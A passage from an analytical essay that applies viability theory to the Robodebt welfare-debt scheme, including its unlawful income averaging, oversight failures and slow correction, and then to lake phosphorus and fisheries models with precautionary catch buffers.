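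The evidence that the rule was unlawful from the start is strong. In November 2014, before the scheme began, an official in the Department of Social Services wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In January 2015 a colleague said the plan would require a change in the law. In Basir's terms, the scheme was already in the forbidden region when it raised its first debt solely from averaged income. A check that required evidence of income for the fortnights behind each debt would have caught the problem without analysing trajectories.

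There was also some drift. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had previously treated averaging as a last resort. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the government adopted the scheme, also calls averaging a longstanding practice in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026). He has a personal stake in the question, but the department's earlier guidelines support him on this narrow point. If officials had already raised some debts from averages alone, the scheme turned an occasional legal mistake into the normal procedure.

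Robodebt's change in scale was too abrupt to call drift. Staff could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, while the plan was for 867,000 interventions in three years, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. This almost tenfold yearly increase came from a budget decision. By the end of 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the legal journal LSJ reports.

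Several of the important steps did not comply with any rule. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that an official in the Department of Human Services deliberately told colleagues in Social Services that the plan would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it. It also concludes that an official in Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving out the legal advice from 2014. The Commission found serious corrupt conduct in both cases but too little admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence.

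Oversight failed partly because it compared the scheme with earlier practice, which could not show whether the debts were lawful. In its report on the online system, the Commonwealth Ombudsman was satisfied that the data matching was unchanged. About 20% of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, a rate consistent with the earlier manual process. In April 2019, the Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising* found that clearer communication had made the procedures fairer and more transparent. Basir's measure of fairness drift has the same weakness, because it compares a system with its own past.

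Correction was also very slow. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, about 35 months later. If the hospital's corrections took that long, its fairness gap could grow by 17.5 points before they took effect, so starting them even at a gap of zero would be too late.

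On this evidence, Robodebt was mainly an unlawful rule that officials applied on a huge scale and, in some cases, concealed. Drift helps explain why averaging seemed normal to them. Better control of the scheme's error rate would not have solved the problem, because the right decision was not to run the scheme. Selbst and colleagues use the term *solutionism trap* for overlooking that the best answer to a problem may involve no new technology.

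The Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations fit this diagnosis. The Commission wanted every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that question. This works as a check before a system starts. The Commission also recommended a body to audit automated decisions and a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman. Both would improve feedback once a system is running.

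### Fisheries and lakes

Viability theory has a longer record in ecology, where some of the important quantities are easier to measure than trust or autonomy. In 2004 Sophie Martin applied it to a lake that receives phosphorus from farms. Too much phosphorus makes a clear lake turn green with algae, and the mud at the bottom then releases more phosphorus. A simplified version of this standard model, with x for the phosphorus in the water and a for the inflow from farms, is

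dx/dt = a − 0.6x + x²/(1 + x²)

The last term is the release from the mud. Martin set a maximum for the phosphorus in the water and, because farmers have to earn a living, a minimum for the inflow. Farmers also cannot change the inflow instantly.

Suppose x must stay below 0.6 and is now 0.5, with an inflow of 0.15. If farmers reduce the inflow by 0.02 a year, x peaks at about 0.57 and then falls. If they reduce it by only 0.01 a year, x passes 0.6 in the third year. So the safety of this allowed state depends on how quickly farmers can act. If the farms need an inflow of at least 0.11, the safe set is empty, because x then rises past 0.6 from any starting level below it. Martin also used the cost of bringing a lake back into its safe set as a measure of its resilience.

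In 2001, Christophe Béné, Luc Doyen and Daniel Gabay published a similar study of fishing. Their model tracked the size of the fish stock and the fishing effort, and required the fleet to cover its costs. Boats and crews cannot leave a fishery quickly, so a fleet that is profitable today may already be too large to avoid a crisis.

Later studies used data from real fisheries. Michel De Lara and colleagues modelled anchovy and hake off Peru with data from 1971 to 1981, and calculated catches that would keep both species above minimum levels in the model forever. Sophie Gourguet and colleagues (2013) studied hake, sole and Norway lobster in the Bay of Biscay, and the profits of the fleets that catch them. Because the number of young fish varies randomly from year to year, the researchers estimated the probability of meeting all the limits over a finite period instead of guaranteeing that they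 would be met.

These are model studies meant to inform managers, not accounts of authorities that adopted a computed safe set. Fisheries managers do use a simpler kind of margin. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises governments on fishing in the north-east Atlantic, sets a minimum for the mass of adult fish in a stock, B_lim. It often adds a buffer for measurement error:

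B_pa = B_lim × e^(1.645σ)

If the error σ is 0.2, the precautionary level B_pa is about 39% above the minimum, B_lim. A stock estimated at B_pa has roughly a 5% chance of being below B_lim. The buffer covers errors in the current estimate, but not a further decline while governments negotiate. The Council can only advise, and European ministers have often set catch limits above the levels its scientists recommended.
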